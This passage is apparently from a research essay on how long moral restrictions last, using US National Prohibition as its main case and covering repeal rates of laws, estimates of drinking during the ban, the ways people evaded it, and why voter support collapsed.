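Freitas-Groff's data cover whether a policy is in place decades later, while Ragusa has studied when repeal comes. In research he describes in LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”*, he searched a legal database for repeals of landmark federal laws enacted between 1951 and 2006. The risk of repeal rose for about five congresses, or ten years, and fell steadily after that. New laws are fairly safe, perhaps because the politicians who passed them are still in office.

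Ragusa counted a law as repealed if Congress had removed at least one of its provisions, which makes the risk of repeal look much higher than it would be for whole laws. In 2010 he estimated a 52% chance that the Affordable Care Act would lose at least one provision in the next Congress if Republicans won only the House of Representatives. The act as a whole survived. His estimate was so high mainly because he assumed the act had about 1,300 provisions.

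Repeals of major laws are much rarer. *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* (Ragusa and Birkhead 2015) counts 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, an average of 1.3 per two-year Congress, based on a search of old newspapers and reference works. This count doesn't show how likely a given major law was to be repealed in a given Congress, because it doesn't include the number of major laws that Congress could have repealed.

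Party politics predicted these repeals best. They were most likely when the majority party was united and had recently returned to power after a long time in the minority, and each condition strengthened the effect of the other. *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws* (2015), a summary by Ragusa and Birkhead, estimates from their model that a one-standard-deviation rise in party unity increased the probability of repeal by 208% for the Republicans who took over Congress in 1995. Tax laws were among the most likely to be repealed, and Congress often repealed wartime laws soon after the war. In their later book, they found little evidence that Congress repeals laws to fix bad policy.

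In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed federal domestic programs created between 1971 and 2003. They found that a program was more likely to end when the party balance in Congress had shifted away from what it was when the program was created. This agrees with Ragusa and Birkhead on the importance of parties, but programs are a poor guide to how long bans last. A program ends if Congress stops funding it, while a ban remains law until somebody acts to remove it, even if the money for enforcing it runs out.

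None of these studies isolates morality laws. Freitas-Groff found similar persistence across broad policy topics and political leanings, which is some reason to think that moral restrictions are not very different, but he had too few cases of any specific kind of policy to rule out an exception. Ragusa and Birkhead single out taxes and war, and Berry and colleagues studied programs that spend money. Anyone forecasting how long a moral restriction on AI will last therefore has to use a rate for laws in general or collect the lifespans of individual bans, such as those on cigarettes. There is even less evidence about rules that companies set themselves. Freitas-Groff guesses that corporate policies don't last as long as laws, but he has no comparable estimate and says he is very unsure.

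### How unusual was the repeal of the Eighteenth Amendment?

Measured against laws in general, National Prohibition ended remarkably early. If just under 80% of policies are in place after a century and the hazard is constant, the hazard is a little over 0.2% a year, and only about 3% of policies would go within fourteen years. The true figure is probably higher because repeals tend to come early. But even if all the losses had come in the first fourteen years, they would amount to little more than 20% of the policies. (Both figures leave out policies that lawmakers repealed and later restored.)

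Constitutional amendments are harder to undo than ordinary laws, and according to TheCollector's *The 21st Amendment*, the Twenty-first is the only one that repealed another. The 27 amendments have been in force for a combined total of about 4,200 years, with one repeal, which gives a repeal rate of roughly 0.02% per amendment per year. This comparison makes Prohibition's repeal look more unusual than it was, because most amendments protect rights or set out how government works, and few people have a reason to campaign for their repeal.

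It is fairer to compare Prohibition with other laws that people fought hard to repeal. *Intensity, Geography, and Time* (Mayhew and Yan, 2025) identifies only three major drives since 1900 to repeal a domestic measure of Congress, based partly on peaks in the number of *New York Times* articles containing both "Congress" and "repeal". Only the drive against the Eighteenth Amendment succeeded. The other two targeted the Affordable Care Act and a clause of the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 that lets states ban compulsory union membership. The Democrats called for the repeal of all or part of Taft–Hartley in nine party platforms, but the clause is still law.

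Attention to Prohibition grew, so fading attention cannot have protected it. Mayhew and Yan describe support for repeal as rising gradually through the 1920s and then soaring. They found more than 700 articles about repeal in the *New York Times* for 1932 and the first half of 1933.

The party pattern fits Prohibition less closely. Ragusa and Birkhead would expect repeals after the Democrats took control of both chambers in March 1933, for the first time since 1919. But the outgoing Congress had already proposed the Twenty-first Amendment in February, and the parties had been equally divided over the original ban. Mayhew and Yan also credit the First World War with the success of prohibition. If they are right, repeal looks more like what usually happens to wartime laws, although the drys had won most of their state referendums before the United States entered the war.

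Opponents in Congress had expected the amendment to fail, and many predicted that it would erode through lack of enforcement. About three dozen members said during the debates that the country could not enforce it. Nine compared it to the Fourteenth or Fifteenth Amendment, which promised Black Americans equal protection and voting rights but which Southern states had ignored for decades without needing to repeal them. Senator Robert La Follette of Wisconsin was "very certain" that a measure like this would "fail of enforcement", but still voted to send it to the states.

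Alcohol bans, however, often ended early. Six of the thirteen state bans enacted from 1851 to 1855 were gone by 1858. Even if all thirteen had begun in 1851, about 9% of the remaining bans would have ended each year, roughly forty times the rate implied by Freitas-Groff's figures. At that rate, fewer than a third of bans would last as long as National Prohibition did.

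## How far Prohibition reduced drinking, and how people evaded it

Americans evaded National Prohibition in large numbers and in many ways, but most estimates show them drinking less in the 1920s than before the First World War. Economists mainly disagree about how much of the fall the law caused. A common explanation for Prohibition's early end is that it did not work, and people who say so often merge the claim that Americans evaded the law with the claim that it made no difference to how much they drank.

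Popular memory of Prohibition may be unrepresentative because most stories about it came from the largest cities, as Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka (2020) point out in *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*. They doubt that New York or Chicago was ever really dry.

### Estimating drinking without sales records

Before 1920 and after 1933, governments taxed alcohol, and their records show roughly how much people bought. Illegal sellers left no such records. For the years between, researchers have to rely on proxies, which are things they can count that tend to rise and fall with drinking. Each proxy has its own weakness:

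- Deaths from liver cirrhosis come mostly from drinking. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, found a correlation of 0.75 between average consumption and average cirrhosis deaths across sixteen countries. But these deaths reflect heavy drinking more than moderate drinking. A damaged liver can also recover if the drinker stops, so deaths may fall soon after drinking falls but take years to rise again.
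- Arrests for drunkenness respond faster, but they also depend on the police. Officers who wanted to show that the ban was working could arrest fewer drunks, or charge them with liquor offences instead.
- Admissions to mental hospitals for alcoholic psychosis cover only the most severe cases, and they depend on how doctors diagnose patients.
- Deaths that doctors put down to alcoholism may include people who drank poisonous liquor, so they can rise even when drinking does not.

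In 1932 the economist Clark Warburton published estimates of alcohol consumption during Prohibition, based on the likely output of illegal producers, death rates and arrests. The economist Mark Thornton summarised them in a 1991 paper for the Cato Institute. On these estimates, consumption was lowest in 1921 and began to rise in 1922. By 1927–30 Americans were buying perhaps 20% less alcohol than in 1911–14.

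In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, Miron and Zwiebel used statistics on deaths, mental health and crime to estimate a deeper fall. By their estimate, consumption first dropped to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then recovered to 60–70% over the next several years. Thornton believes that drinking would probably have passed its pre-Prohibition level if the law had stayed in force. Miron and Zwiebel's estimates give this little support, because they show consumption at about the same level just after repeal as in the later years of the ban.

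Tax records from after repeal suggest that drinking was lower still. Blocker, in Skeptic, puts consumption at 1.2 gallons of pure alcohol per person of drinking age, against 2.6 gallons before Prohibition. Jacks and colleagues report that consumption was 37% of its 1910 level in 1934 and still only 58% in 1939. The Depression explains some of this, because people had less to spend. As a rough comparison, consumption per person of cigarettes, which stayed legal, fell by about 15% between 1929 and 1933. The tax records presumably also miss liquor that people still bought from bootleggers.

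Alcohol consumption in America did not exceed its pre-Prohibition level until the early 1970s. In a 1939 poll, 42% said they did not drink. Blocker concludes that Prohibition taught many people temperate habits that outlived it. The long delay fits this conclusion, but the effects of those habits are hard to separate from the effects of a decade of poverty.

### The fall that began before 1920

Cirrhosis killed an average of 7.3 in every 100,000 Americans a year during Prohibition, compared with 11.5 across the earlier and later years of the century. Dills and Miron argue that most of the fall came before the national ban began in 1920. The death rate began to decline slowly in 1908 and faster around 1916. By 1919 it had almost reached its 1920 level, and the general decline stopped in 1920. Many writers have credited the law with cutting cirrhosis by almost half because they compared a year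 such as 1915 with one such as 1925, which counts the earlier fall as an effect of the ban.

State bans might seem to explain the early fall, since 31 states had passed one by 1918. But these were mostly rural states, and 52% of Americans still lived in wet ones. The steepest falls in cirrhosis were in states that stayed wet until 1920, including New York, Pennsylvania and New Jersey. To measure the effect of state bans, Dills and Miron fitted this equation to death rates for each state and year:

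c(i,t) = a(i) + g·p(i,t) + r·c(i,t−1) + b(t) + e(i,t)

Here c is the cirrhosis death rate in state i in year t, and p is 1 if the state had a ban and 0 if it did not. The term a(i) allows for lasting differences between states, and b(t) for anything that affected the whole country in a given year. The equation includes the previous year's death rate because cirrhosis changes slowly, and e is the remaining error. The effect of a state ban is g, and its sign changed depending on the years included. Even in the version most favourable to Prohibition's supporters, state bans reduced cirrhosis by less than 1% in the years up to 1933.

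The same method cannot measure the effect of the national ban, because the ban began everywhere at once and b(t) would absorb its effect. Dills and Miron therefore replaced that term with specific influences, such as alcohol taxes, income and the age of the population. They also included the British cirrhosis rate as a rough measure of temperance feeling, which was spreading in several countries. Depending on which influences they included, the estimated effect of the national ban ranged from a 21% increase in cirrhosis to a 31% reduction. The average was a 12.6% reduction, and they conclude that constitutional prohibition cut cirrhosis by about 10–20%.

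That is a smaller effect than older writers claimed, but it would imply a larger fall in drinking, because Dills and Miron estimate that a 1% fall in drinking reduces cirrhosis by only 0.4–0.7%. At that rate, a 10–20% fall in cirrhosis would imply that the ban reduced drinking by between about 15% and nearly half. That range includes both Warburton's figure and Miron and Zwiebel's figures for the later years.

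The size of the law's effect also depends on what counts as Prohibition. Congress closed the distilleries in 1917 and the breweries in 1918, and banned sales of liquor from July 1919. If these measures caused the early fall in cirrhosis, federal restrictions as a whole achieved much more than the constitutional ban alone. Dills and Miron are sceptical, because the decline had begun years earlier, Congress provided no money for enforcement, and people could still drink existing stocks. They suggest that falling immigration changed the population, and that war and the 1918 influenza killed some people who would otherwise have died of cirrhosis. Thornton adds that deaths from alcoholism and cirrhosis also fell in Britain, Ireland and Denmark during the war, and kept falling in the 1920s without prohibition.

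Drunkenness arrests follow a similar pattern. In *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, Dills, Jacobson and Miron used police figures collected by two rival organisations, the World League Against Alcoholism, which supported Prohibition, and the Moderation League, which opposed it. The two sets mostly agree, so deliberate distortion by either side is less likely. Arrests fell for eight years in a row until 1920, rose again, and levelled off in 1923 at 36–52% below their pre-1918 average. After adjusting for taxes, income, age and existing trends in each city, the researchers estimated that Prohibition reduced arrests by about 20–30% in 1920–22 and had roughly no effect in 1923–25.

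The second of those results is weak because the World League's figures end in 1923 and cover only one year of the later period. Neither set of figures covers more than fourteen years, which is very little for separating the effects of six national influences.

In *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, Miron (1999) goes further and concludes that Prohibition had a modest effect on drinking and possibly even increased it. He suggests that the ban may have made alcohol more attractive, or that prices may not have risen much because illegal sellers avoided taxes and regulation. Dills and Miron dispute the common claim that prices rose at least fivefold. They argue that the original price comparisons ignored general inflation of about 75%, and that the cheapest illegal drinks sometimes cost less than legal drinks had. However, Jeffrey Miron wrote or co-wrote all four of these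 economic studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent researchers would be.

### Deaths after repeal

Jacks and colleagues studied the end of the ban. States and counties legalised alcohol at different times after 1933, so the researchers could compare changes in death rates in cities where it became legal with changes over the same years in cities where it stayed banned. They collected data on deaths from 25 causes in 963 cities for 1933–36, but left the 17 largest cities out of the main analysis.

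In the years after a city legalized alcohol sales, its death rate from accidents other than car crashes was 11.6% lower than it would otherwise have been. That amounts to about 3,277 fewer urban deaths a year. Jacks and colleagues think safer alcohol was the reason. Bootleggers had been redistilling industrial alcohol, and from the mid-1920s the government required manufacturers to add large amounts of methanol, a poison that is nearly impossible to remove. Earlier estimates of deaths from poisoned alcohol ranged from 1,600 to 11,700 a year.

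But the city records group poisonings with other accidents, such as lightning strikes and snakebites. In a sample of individual death records from Ohio, deaths from "other acute poisonings" fell by 30% after repeal, but total deaths also fell, by 17%. Among 360 larger cities with longer records, the reduction in accidental deaths was no longer statistically detectable by the fourth year.

Repeal had a worse effect on infants. In an earlier study, the same researchers found that it added 2.40 infant deaths per 1,000 live births in counties that went wet, and 2.82 in dry counties with wet neighbours. They attribute 4,493 extra infant deaths a year to repeal, more than the accidental deaths it prevented, and conclude that repeal's immediate effect on public health was probably negative. If mothers' drinking caused these deaths, Prohibition must have led some women to drink less or not at all.

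### How people got alcohol

The Wickersham Commission, appointed by President Hoover to study law enforcement, described the illegal supply of alcohol in 1931 in a chapter called *Enforcement*. Many of the methods it described depended on something the law allowed.

People with enough money could stock up during the year between ratification and the start of the ban. Warburton thought buyers had already been stockpiling before the wartime restrictions.

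Households could also make their own wine. Some federal courts ruled that the Volstead Act's alcohol limit did not apply to its exception for homemade fruit juice, so a jury had to decide in each case whether a homemade wine was intoxicating. In practice, the government left home winemakers alone. Grape growers sold concentrate that buyers could dilute and ferment. Some packages carried a warning not to leave the mixture in a cupboard for twenty days, because it would turn into wine.

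Beer drinkers could buy malt syrup or wort, the boiled mash from which brewers make beer. Wort contains no alcohol until someone adds yeast, so the act did not effectively control it. Illegal distillers used corn sugar, whose output grew sixfold between 1919 and 1929. The commission noted that these legal industries gave many influential and otherwise law-abiding people a financial interest in weak enforcement.

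Other suppliers abused permits. A worker at a near-beer brewery could fill kegs before the plant removed the alcohol. Revoking a brewery's permit also ended inspectors' right to enter without a search warrant. Industrial alcohol reached the illegal market through the plants that added chemicals to make it undrinkable, and through businesses with permits to use it. The director of Prohibition estimated that nine million proof gallons were diverted in the year to June 1930, even though controls had improved since the worst period in 1926.

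People could also get alcohol legally with a doctor's prescription. Congress barred doctors from prescribing beer in 1921 and limited each doctor to 100 liquor prescriptions every ninety days. Even so, the Cato Institute paper reports that the amount of liquor physicians and hospitals sold doubled between 1923 and 1931. Some people also got wine under the exemption for religious rites, but by 1931 the commission no longer saw this as a serious problem.

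Smugglers brought in whisky, mostly from Canada, by road, rail, boat and aeroplane. Customs officers at the ports usually examined one case in ten, and smugglers who came by sea could profit if they landed one boatload in five. When agencies coordinated their patrols at Detroit, smugglers moved to other points along the river.

By 1931 illegal distilling had become the largest source of illegal liquor. Federal agents seized six times as many stills in 1929 as in 1913, but the commission thought that at least as many were still operating. The businesses that ran them treated seizures as a normal cost. They paid their workers' fines, supported the families of those in prison and rehired the workers on release.

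Drinkers bought much of this liquor in speakeasies, or illegal bars. By one account, Rochester, New York, had twice as many speakeasies as the saloons that Prohibition had closed. That count is a poor measure of how much people drank, since speakeasies were usually smaller than saloons. But speakeasies were harder to regulate, and the Consumers Union noted in a report on drugs that they stayed open day and night, whereas saloons had had legal closing hours.

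### From beer to spirits

Bootleggers preferred spirits to beer because spirits were more compact, the same reason western farmers had distilled their grain. At typical strengths, a truckload of spirits contains about nine times as much alcohol as a truckload of beer, and the risk of being caught is much the same. Richard Cowan used the term "iron law of prohibition" for the general claim that a banned substance becomes more potent as enforcement intensifies.

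Thornton's best evidence for it comes from prices collected by Irving Fisher, an economist who supported Prohibition. The price of beer rose by more than 700% and the price of spirits by 270%, so beer became about twice as expensive relative to spirits. Americans had spent roughly equal amounts on beer and spirits before the ban, but Thornton writes that producers made almost only spirits and fortified wine during it. He adds that most estimates put illegal drinks at least 1.5 times as strong as the same drinks before or after the ban.

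The shift towards spirits is well established, but sources disagree about its size. Thornton says that Americans drank more spirits than before Prohibition, while Blocker, in Skeptic, says that the volume stayed below its earlier level. Spirits can take a larger share of a smaller total, so the shift does not show that people drank more alcohol overall.

Factors other than bulk also influenced what people drank. Wine became more popular partly because the government tolerated home winemaking. Beer also survived. The Wickersham Commission described gangs making fortunes from it and reported growing demand in several large cities. Home brewers made strong beer, but the commission said this was because they could not easily make a light one. One national ban can show that drinkers moved to stronger products, but Cowan's law is about the intensity of enforcement, so testing it would require comparing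 places or years in which enforcement differed.

### A law that had an effect and still fell

Prohibition probably reduced drinking substantially in its first years and by a smaller, uncertain amount later, but voters still repealed it. *The Creation of the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism* quotes the Cooperative Commission on the Study of Alcoholism, which accepted that problem drinking had declined but wrote that many Americans had experienced the law as "an intolerable abridgement of personal freedom".

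Evasion may even have helped the law survive for a time. Blocker points out that weak enforcement let people who drank but voted dry keep drinking while denying alcohol to others. If there were many such voters, stricter enforcement could have reduced support for Prohibition, and widespread evasion was not in itself a sign that repeal was near.

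## Why support for Prohibition collapsed

Voters turned against Prohibition in every region, most of all in the Northeast. García-Jimeno compared liquor referendums held before the bans took effect with votes held in the later years of National Prohibition or just after repeal. Between the two sets of votes, the share of counties with a dry majority fell from three-quarters to 35%. The wet share of the vote rose by about 30 percentage points in the Northeast, 20 in the Midwest and West, and 10 in the South.

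The shift against Prohibition was largest in counties where residents were more likely to drink. García-Jimeno rated each county's "wetness" by its religious make-up (Catholics, Lutherans, Jews and Orthodox Christians were the least dry), its share of immigrants and Black residents, and its share of people aged 15 to 44. Almost every county in the wetter half moved against Prohibition, while many in the drier half moved towards it. The comparison excludes some of the wettest states, such as New York and Pennsylvania, because they held no referendum before the national ban.

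The timing also needs explaining. Dry candidates won easily in 1928, but voters chose repeal by about three to one in 1933.

### Learning what enforcement cost

García-Jimeno argues that most people kept their moral views about alcohol but changed their minds about what the law cost. In the model, citizens differ in two attitudes:

- A moral view, z, measures how much a person dislikes other people's drinking. It never changes, and children inherit it from their parents.
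- A belief, m, is a person's estimate of how much extra crime their city will have if the police suppress drinking. A negative m means that the person expects enforcement to reduce crime, as the drys had promised.

Each year then has four steps:

1. Citizens vote on how much of the city's budget to spend on police, and the median voter's choice wins. People want more police if they strongly dislike drinking, and fewer if they expect enforcement to cause crime.
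2. The police suppress some of the city's drinking. The same officers deal with ordinary crime, so a city cannot go easy on bootleggers by cutting its police without also going easy on burglars.
3. The illegal trade produces violence. The extra homicides are proportional to the amount of drinking suppressed, at a rate θ that varies between cities and that nobody knows in advance.
4. Citizens see the homicide rate, revise their beliefs and pass them on to their children, who vote the following year. (Each generation votes only once, which keeps the mathematics simple.)

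Citizens revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining an earlier estimate with new evidence. In simplified notation,

new m = m + K(x − m), where K = vw² / (vw² + n)

Here x is the value of θ implied by this year's homicides, and K is the weight citizens give it. K is larger if citizens were unsure beforehand (a high v) or if the police suppressed a lot of drinking (a high w). K is smaller if homicides vary a lot by chance (a high n).

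Suppose, with invented numbers, that voters in a city expect one fewer homicide per 100,000 people for each tenth of the city's drinking that the police suppress (m = −1). The police suppress two tenths (w = 2), so voters expect two fewer homicides per 100,000. Instead, the city has four more than it would otherwise have had, so x = 4/2 = 2. If v = 1 and n = 12, then K = 4/16 = 0.25, and the new belief is −1 + 0.25 × 3 = −0.25. Voters still expect enforcement to reduce homicides, but only by a quarter as much as before.

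They now vote again. Support for enforcement depends roughly on z − m, and proportional changes in it matter most. It falls from 2 to 1.25 for a moderate voter (z = 1), a drop of more than a third, but only from 6 to 5.25 for a committed dry (z = 5), a drop of an eighth. The same evidence therefore moves moderates much more than committed drys.

Voters learn very little when enforcement is weak. If the police had suppressed only 5% of the drinking, K would have been about 0.02, and the belief would have moved only to −0.94, even if homicides had again implied x = 2. Voters also learn slowly just after a ban begins, because illegal suppliers need time to organise and there is still little trade to fight over.

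### What the city records show

García-Jimeno collected homicide rates, drunkenness arrests and police spending for American cities between 1911 and 1936. The arrest figures end in 1929, so the full model covers only 1911–1929, using 66 cities in 31 states. Nobody surveyed residents about their beliefs, so García-Jimeno infers these from each city's police spending, and infers moral views mainly from religious membership. In the model, the rise in police spending early in Prohibition implies that voters were very optimistic about the law.

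In the published version of the study (2016), García-Jimeno attributes a 15% increase in the homicide rate to Prohibition enforcement. He also estimates that the alcohol market recovered to 60% of its former size as cities learned and adjusted their enforcement.

The 2011 working paper gives somewhat different figures. It puts the increase in homicides at 15–20%, or 23% for a city with average characteristics. It also estimates that the alcohol market was only about a third smaller at its lowest point, nearly four years after a ban began. Even that low point is higher than the level to which the market recovers in the published version. The homicide estimate seems less sensitive to changes in the model than the alcohol market estimate.

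Other evidence links bans to violence. In one version of their study of repeal, Jacks and colleagues found that homicide rates fell by 14.7% in cities that legalised alcohol. Bodenhorn, in *Blind Tigers and Redtape Cocktails*, found that homicides rose in South Carolina after 1893, when the state banned private liquor sales and opened its dispensaries. García-Jimeno's (2016) *Supplement to “The Political Economy of Moral Conflict”* links repeal to a fall of about 4.6 homicides per 100,000 people in a city of average wetness, but only 0.2 in the driest city. That fits the model, because a ban should cause less violence where fewer people want to drink.

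A simpler comparison of cities before and after their bans began is less conclusive. In the working paper, the homicide rate peaked about ten years into a ban, at 3.1 per 100,000 above its earlier level, but the standard error was 2.7, so the result is also consistent with no effect.

The evidence that voters learned about crime is more indirect than the evidence on homicides. García-Jimeno's model with learning fitted the data much better than a version in which beliefs never changed. It also predicted the fall in police spending and homicides after 1929, though García-Jimeno had not used those years to estimate it. But both versions treat an individual's moral views as fixed. If people had gradually become less opposed to drinking, they would also have wanted less enforcement, and this could appear in the model as learning about crime.

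The timing also fits poorly with the learning explanation. Complaints about crime began almost at once. In September 1921 *The Prohibition Issue*, a commentary for British readers, reported claims that violent crime was more frequent than ever and that every class was disregarding the law, but it also noted that prohibition candidates kept winning elections. The homicide rate began to fall around 1926, several years before most voters turned against the ban.

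Slow learning could explain some of this delay. On the working paper's scale, the average city began with a belief of −1.31, while the true value averaged 1.37. By 1929, the average belief had risen only to −0.57. After a decade, the average city had covered little more than a quarter of the distance and still expected enforcement to reduce crime. This fits Hoover's victory in 1928, but it leaves much of the collapse in support over the next four years unexplained. García-Jimeno suggests that people may have learned faster than the model allows, because the model excludes learning from news about other cities.

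Other harms from the law peaked later than homicides. According to the García-Jimeno supplement, 54 officers were killed or injured while enforcing Prohibition in 1923–24, and 227 in 1929–30. By then states and cities were withdrawing from enforcement, and the federal government was making a last attempt to control the trade. Federal prosecutions for liquor offences had already risen from just over 100 per million people in 1920 to almost 500 in 1925, when they made up 80% of all federal criminal prosecutions. To cope, courts held "bargain days", when defendants could plead guilty and pay a small fine.

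### A committed dry changes position

John D. Rockefeller Jr., heir to the Standard Oil fortune, was a committed supporter of Prohibition who turned against it. In a statement quoted by García-Jimeno, he recalled hoping that the public would support the law and come to recognise the "evil effects of alcohol", but said he had "slowly and reluctantly come to believe" that this had not happened. He wrote that people were drinking more, speakeasies had replaced saloons, many of the best citizens openly ignored the law, and crime had reached a level never seen before.

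Rockefeller still thought alcohol did great harm, so his reversal fits a model in which moral views stay fixed while beliefs change. But he also cited increased drinking and declining respect for the law, and citizens in the model don't learn about either. He was probably wrong that drinking had increased, but mistaken beliefs can also change people's minds.

### If voters had started with different views

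García-Jimeno used the 2011 model to estimate how Prohibition would have gone in a more polarised society, where disapproval of drinking is stronger but more people drink. The model predicts that opinion about the law's effects would have changed much faster. If disapproval and drinking had both been one standard deviation higher, the median city would have reached its 1929 beliefs by 1923, or by 1921 if both had been two standard deviations higher.

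The more polarised cities would have learned faster, but they would also have enforced the law harder, and the median city would have had an extra 1.37 homicides per 100,000 people a year in the milder case and 2.9 in the more extreme one. Their voters would also have been more willing to tolerate crime for the sake of the ban, so polarisation speeds up learning but does not necessarily bring repeal sooner.

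García-Jimeno concludes that Prohibition might have lasted longer if voters had known from the start how much crime enforcement would cause. The model predicts that the median city would then have cut enforcement to almost half the level in the main estimates. Homicides would have stayed about the same, because fewer police would have meant less violence in the liquor trade but more ordinary crime. Voters would have seen roughly what they expected and had little reason to change their minds.

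Voters with accurate beliefs about Prohibition's effects might never have adopted it. Committed drys were too few to pass it alone, so they needed the votes of people who had no strong moral view but expected good results. This made the law vulnerable if the results disappointed those voters.

### The Depression and liquor taxes

Blocker argues in Skeptic that the Depression ended Prohibition. Opponents of Prohibition had complained throughout the 1920s about crime, federal power and its failure to stop people drinking, but voters still elected Hoover in 1928. Four years later, many of the same voters chose Roosevelt. The main change between the two elections was the economic collapse.

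Supporters of repeal said it would create jobs and raise tax revenue. Federal revenue from spirits had fallen from $365 million in 1919 to less than $13 million in 1929, and revenue from beer had fallen from $117 million to almost nothing. Governments could do without this money while other revenue was growing. Once the Depression began, supporters of repeal could argue that a liquor tax would pay for relief to suffering families. Prohibition's defenders had also encouraged voters to credit it with the prosperity of the 1920s, which left them open to blame when that prosperity ended.

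This explanation fits the timing of repeal better than any other. But the 1928 election is an imperfect measure of support for Prohibition, because Hoover also benefited from prosperity and from prejudice against Smith, who was Catholic. Some states also turned against the law before the crash. New York repealed its enforcement law in 1923, when the economy was growing and homicides had not yet peaked. García-Jimeno attributes this to the state's large urban population, which had never thought drinking was wrong.

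The García-Jimeno supplement tests whether the need for revenue turned voters against the ban. If it did, cities with weaker finances should have moved further towards the wets. The supplement compares the wet vote in more than 120 cities with the gap between each city's revenue and costs. It found no correlation for 1928, before the Depression, or for 1931, in the middle of it. The change in cities' finances between those years did not predict the change in the vote either.

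This result is evidence against a local version of the revenue explanation, but not against Blocker's. The liquor taxes lost to Prohibition had mainly gone to the federal government, so a city's own finances are a poor measure of how much its voters wanted those taxes back. Unemployment, which the test does not include, may also have mattered more to voters than public finances. And if the Depression turned voters against the ban everywhere at once, comparing cities would not show that effect.

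The Depression hit dry counties as well as wet ones, yet many of the driest counties did not turn against Prohibition. The economic crisis seems to have swayed people who already had doubts, or who liked to drink, much more than people who thought alcohol was wrong.

### A stricter law than voters expected

Many supporters of Prohibition had not expected the Volstead Act to ban beer and light wine. Blocker describes the shock of voters who saw nothing wrong with their own drinking and had wanted only to discipline other people. The act went further than any local ban and many state bans. It also seemed undemocratic because it came after the Eighteenth Amendment had been ratified.

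The referendum results are consistent with this account. Among the wetter half of counties, the shift against Prohibition was largest where the early dry vote had been highest. These counties probably contained many people who drank but voted dry. However, their voters would also have had the most to learn about crime, so the pattern does not show whether they were disappointed with the law's scope or with its results.

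The strictness of the act cannot explain the timing of repeal, because the act was as strict in 1921 as in 1932. Supporters of Prohibition also won several state referendums after Congress passed it. Brewers had the most obvious reason to fight Prohibition, but they could do little because it had largely destroyed their industry. The country had 1,300 breweries making full-strength beer in 1916 and none ten years later.

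The Anti-Saloon League's refusal to compromise also weakened support for Prohibition. Its dominant faction insisted on zero-tolerance enforcement, and in Blocker's account this associated the League with the Ku Klux Klan and other intolerant groups. Young people came to see Prohibition as part of a suffocating status quo. Yet the League had not pressed Congress for enough money for strict enforcement, partly to avoid a conflict with Southern officials over states' rights.

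A stricter League might have lost support even faster. In another of the 2011 simulations, García-Jimeno gave drys complete control over local enforcement, and beliefs about crime changed about two years earlier than in the main estimates. When wets had control, enforcement was so weak that cities took until 1929 to reach the beliefs they would otherwise have held in 1925.

Prohibition might have survived if its supporters had accepted beer and light wine and kept the ban on spirits. Blocker thinks a milder law might have met the economic demands of 1933 while still controlling the most dangerous kinds of drinking. Voters still approved full repeal after beer became legal that spring, but by then the repeal campaign had great momentum. Legalizing beer in the mid-1920s could have turned out differently, because it would have given unhappy moderates something to support besides repeal.

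### Organised opponents and changing attitudes to drink

The Association Against the Prohibition Amendment, the leading anti-Prohibition organisation of the 1920s, drew its support mainly from conservative businessmen who objected to the power that Prohibition gave the federal government. In 1928 it began an advertising campaign about the law's ill effects. In 1929 women founded the Women's Organization for National Prohibition Reform, which attracted hundreds of thousands of members. Opposition from so many women weakened the Prohibitionists' claim to be protecting the home.

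According to Blocker, these groups directed opposition to the law but did not create it. The businessmen's arguments had little effect on elections before the Depression, despite generous funding. Once opinion had changed, the groups helped bring about repeal by promoting the use of elected state conventions.

Their campaigns may also have helped voters learn about the effects of Prohibition faster. A voter in a quiet town could read in an advertisement about effects in Chicago that they could not see for themselves. But the women's organisation began in the same year as the crash, so its influence is hard to separate from the Depression's.

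Before 1920, novels, plays and films rarely showed drinking in a good light, and most family magazines refused liquor advertisements. In the 1920s novelists began to portray drinking more favourably, followed by film-makers and then by newspapers and magazines. Women also began to drink in speakeasies, where the masculine customs of the saloon did not apply.

These changes could have weakened the moral case against alcohol, which García-Jimeno's model treats as fixed. Blocker doubts that they caused repeal, since voters elected Hoover in 1928, during the Jazz Age, and repealed the ban during the Depression. Surveys from the late 1930s also show two-fifths of Americans still supported national prohibition. A cultural change can build for years before it affects an election, so Hoover's victory does not rule out a cultural cause. But the surveys suggest that a large minority had kept their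 moral views, or at least their preference for a ban.

### Conditions for collapse

The same evidence could mean that people learned more about Prohibition's effects or that their moral views changed, because either would make them want less enforcement. Learning and the Depression are easier to combine as explanations. Learning made the ban seem more harmful, and the Depression made the loss of jobs and tax revenue harder to bear. The two explanations conflict only on whether repeal would have happened without an economic crisis, and comparing cities cannot settle that. The most plausible account is that by 1929 doubts had spread through the parts of the country where Prohibition was less popular, and that the Depression then made opposition to it a national majority view.

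The law's strictness and the League's refusal to compromise help explain why that majority chose repeal over a milder ban, and the organised opposition helps explain how repeal passed so quickly. House Republicans had backed the Eighteenth Amendment by more than two to one. In February 1933, they voted for its repeal by 109 to 89 and Democrats by 179 to 32, according to the roll calls in the García-Jimeno supplement.

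If this account is right, support for a moral restriction is most likely to collapse under these conditions:

- **Conditional support.** Many supporters back the restriction because they expect good results, and would not defend it for its own sake.
- **Visible costs.** Many people still want the forbidden thing, and the authorities enforce the rule enough to cause harm that voters notice and blame on it.
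- **No middle option.** The rule's defenders refuse to narrow it, so people who dislike part of it have to oppose all of it.
- **An outside shock.** Some new event makes the restriction more expensive to keep, and gives people a reason to drop it without having to approve of what it forbids.
- **A route to repeal.** Opponents are organised and have a legal procedure that the rule's defenders cannot block.

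The evidence is strongest for the first two conditions because it comes from comparing many cities and counties. The evidence for the other three is the order of events in one country, and repeal might have happened without one of them.

The second condition suggests that weak enforcement can also protect a law from repeal by limiting the evidence against it. In Oklahoma, which stayed dry after 1933, a local judge whom García-Jimeno cites said that no candidate could be elected sheriff if voters knew he intended to enforce the ban.

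## Which other moral campaigns faded and which lasted

National Prohibition alone is a poor basis for a forecast because it is famous for having failed. Adding more cases helps only if they aren't also chosen because they failed. The state bans on cigarettes, the bans on lotteries and Hollywood's code against immoral films all ended too, but a list made up only of failures would suggest that moral restrictions never last even if most were permanent.

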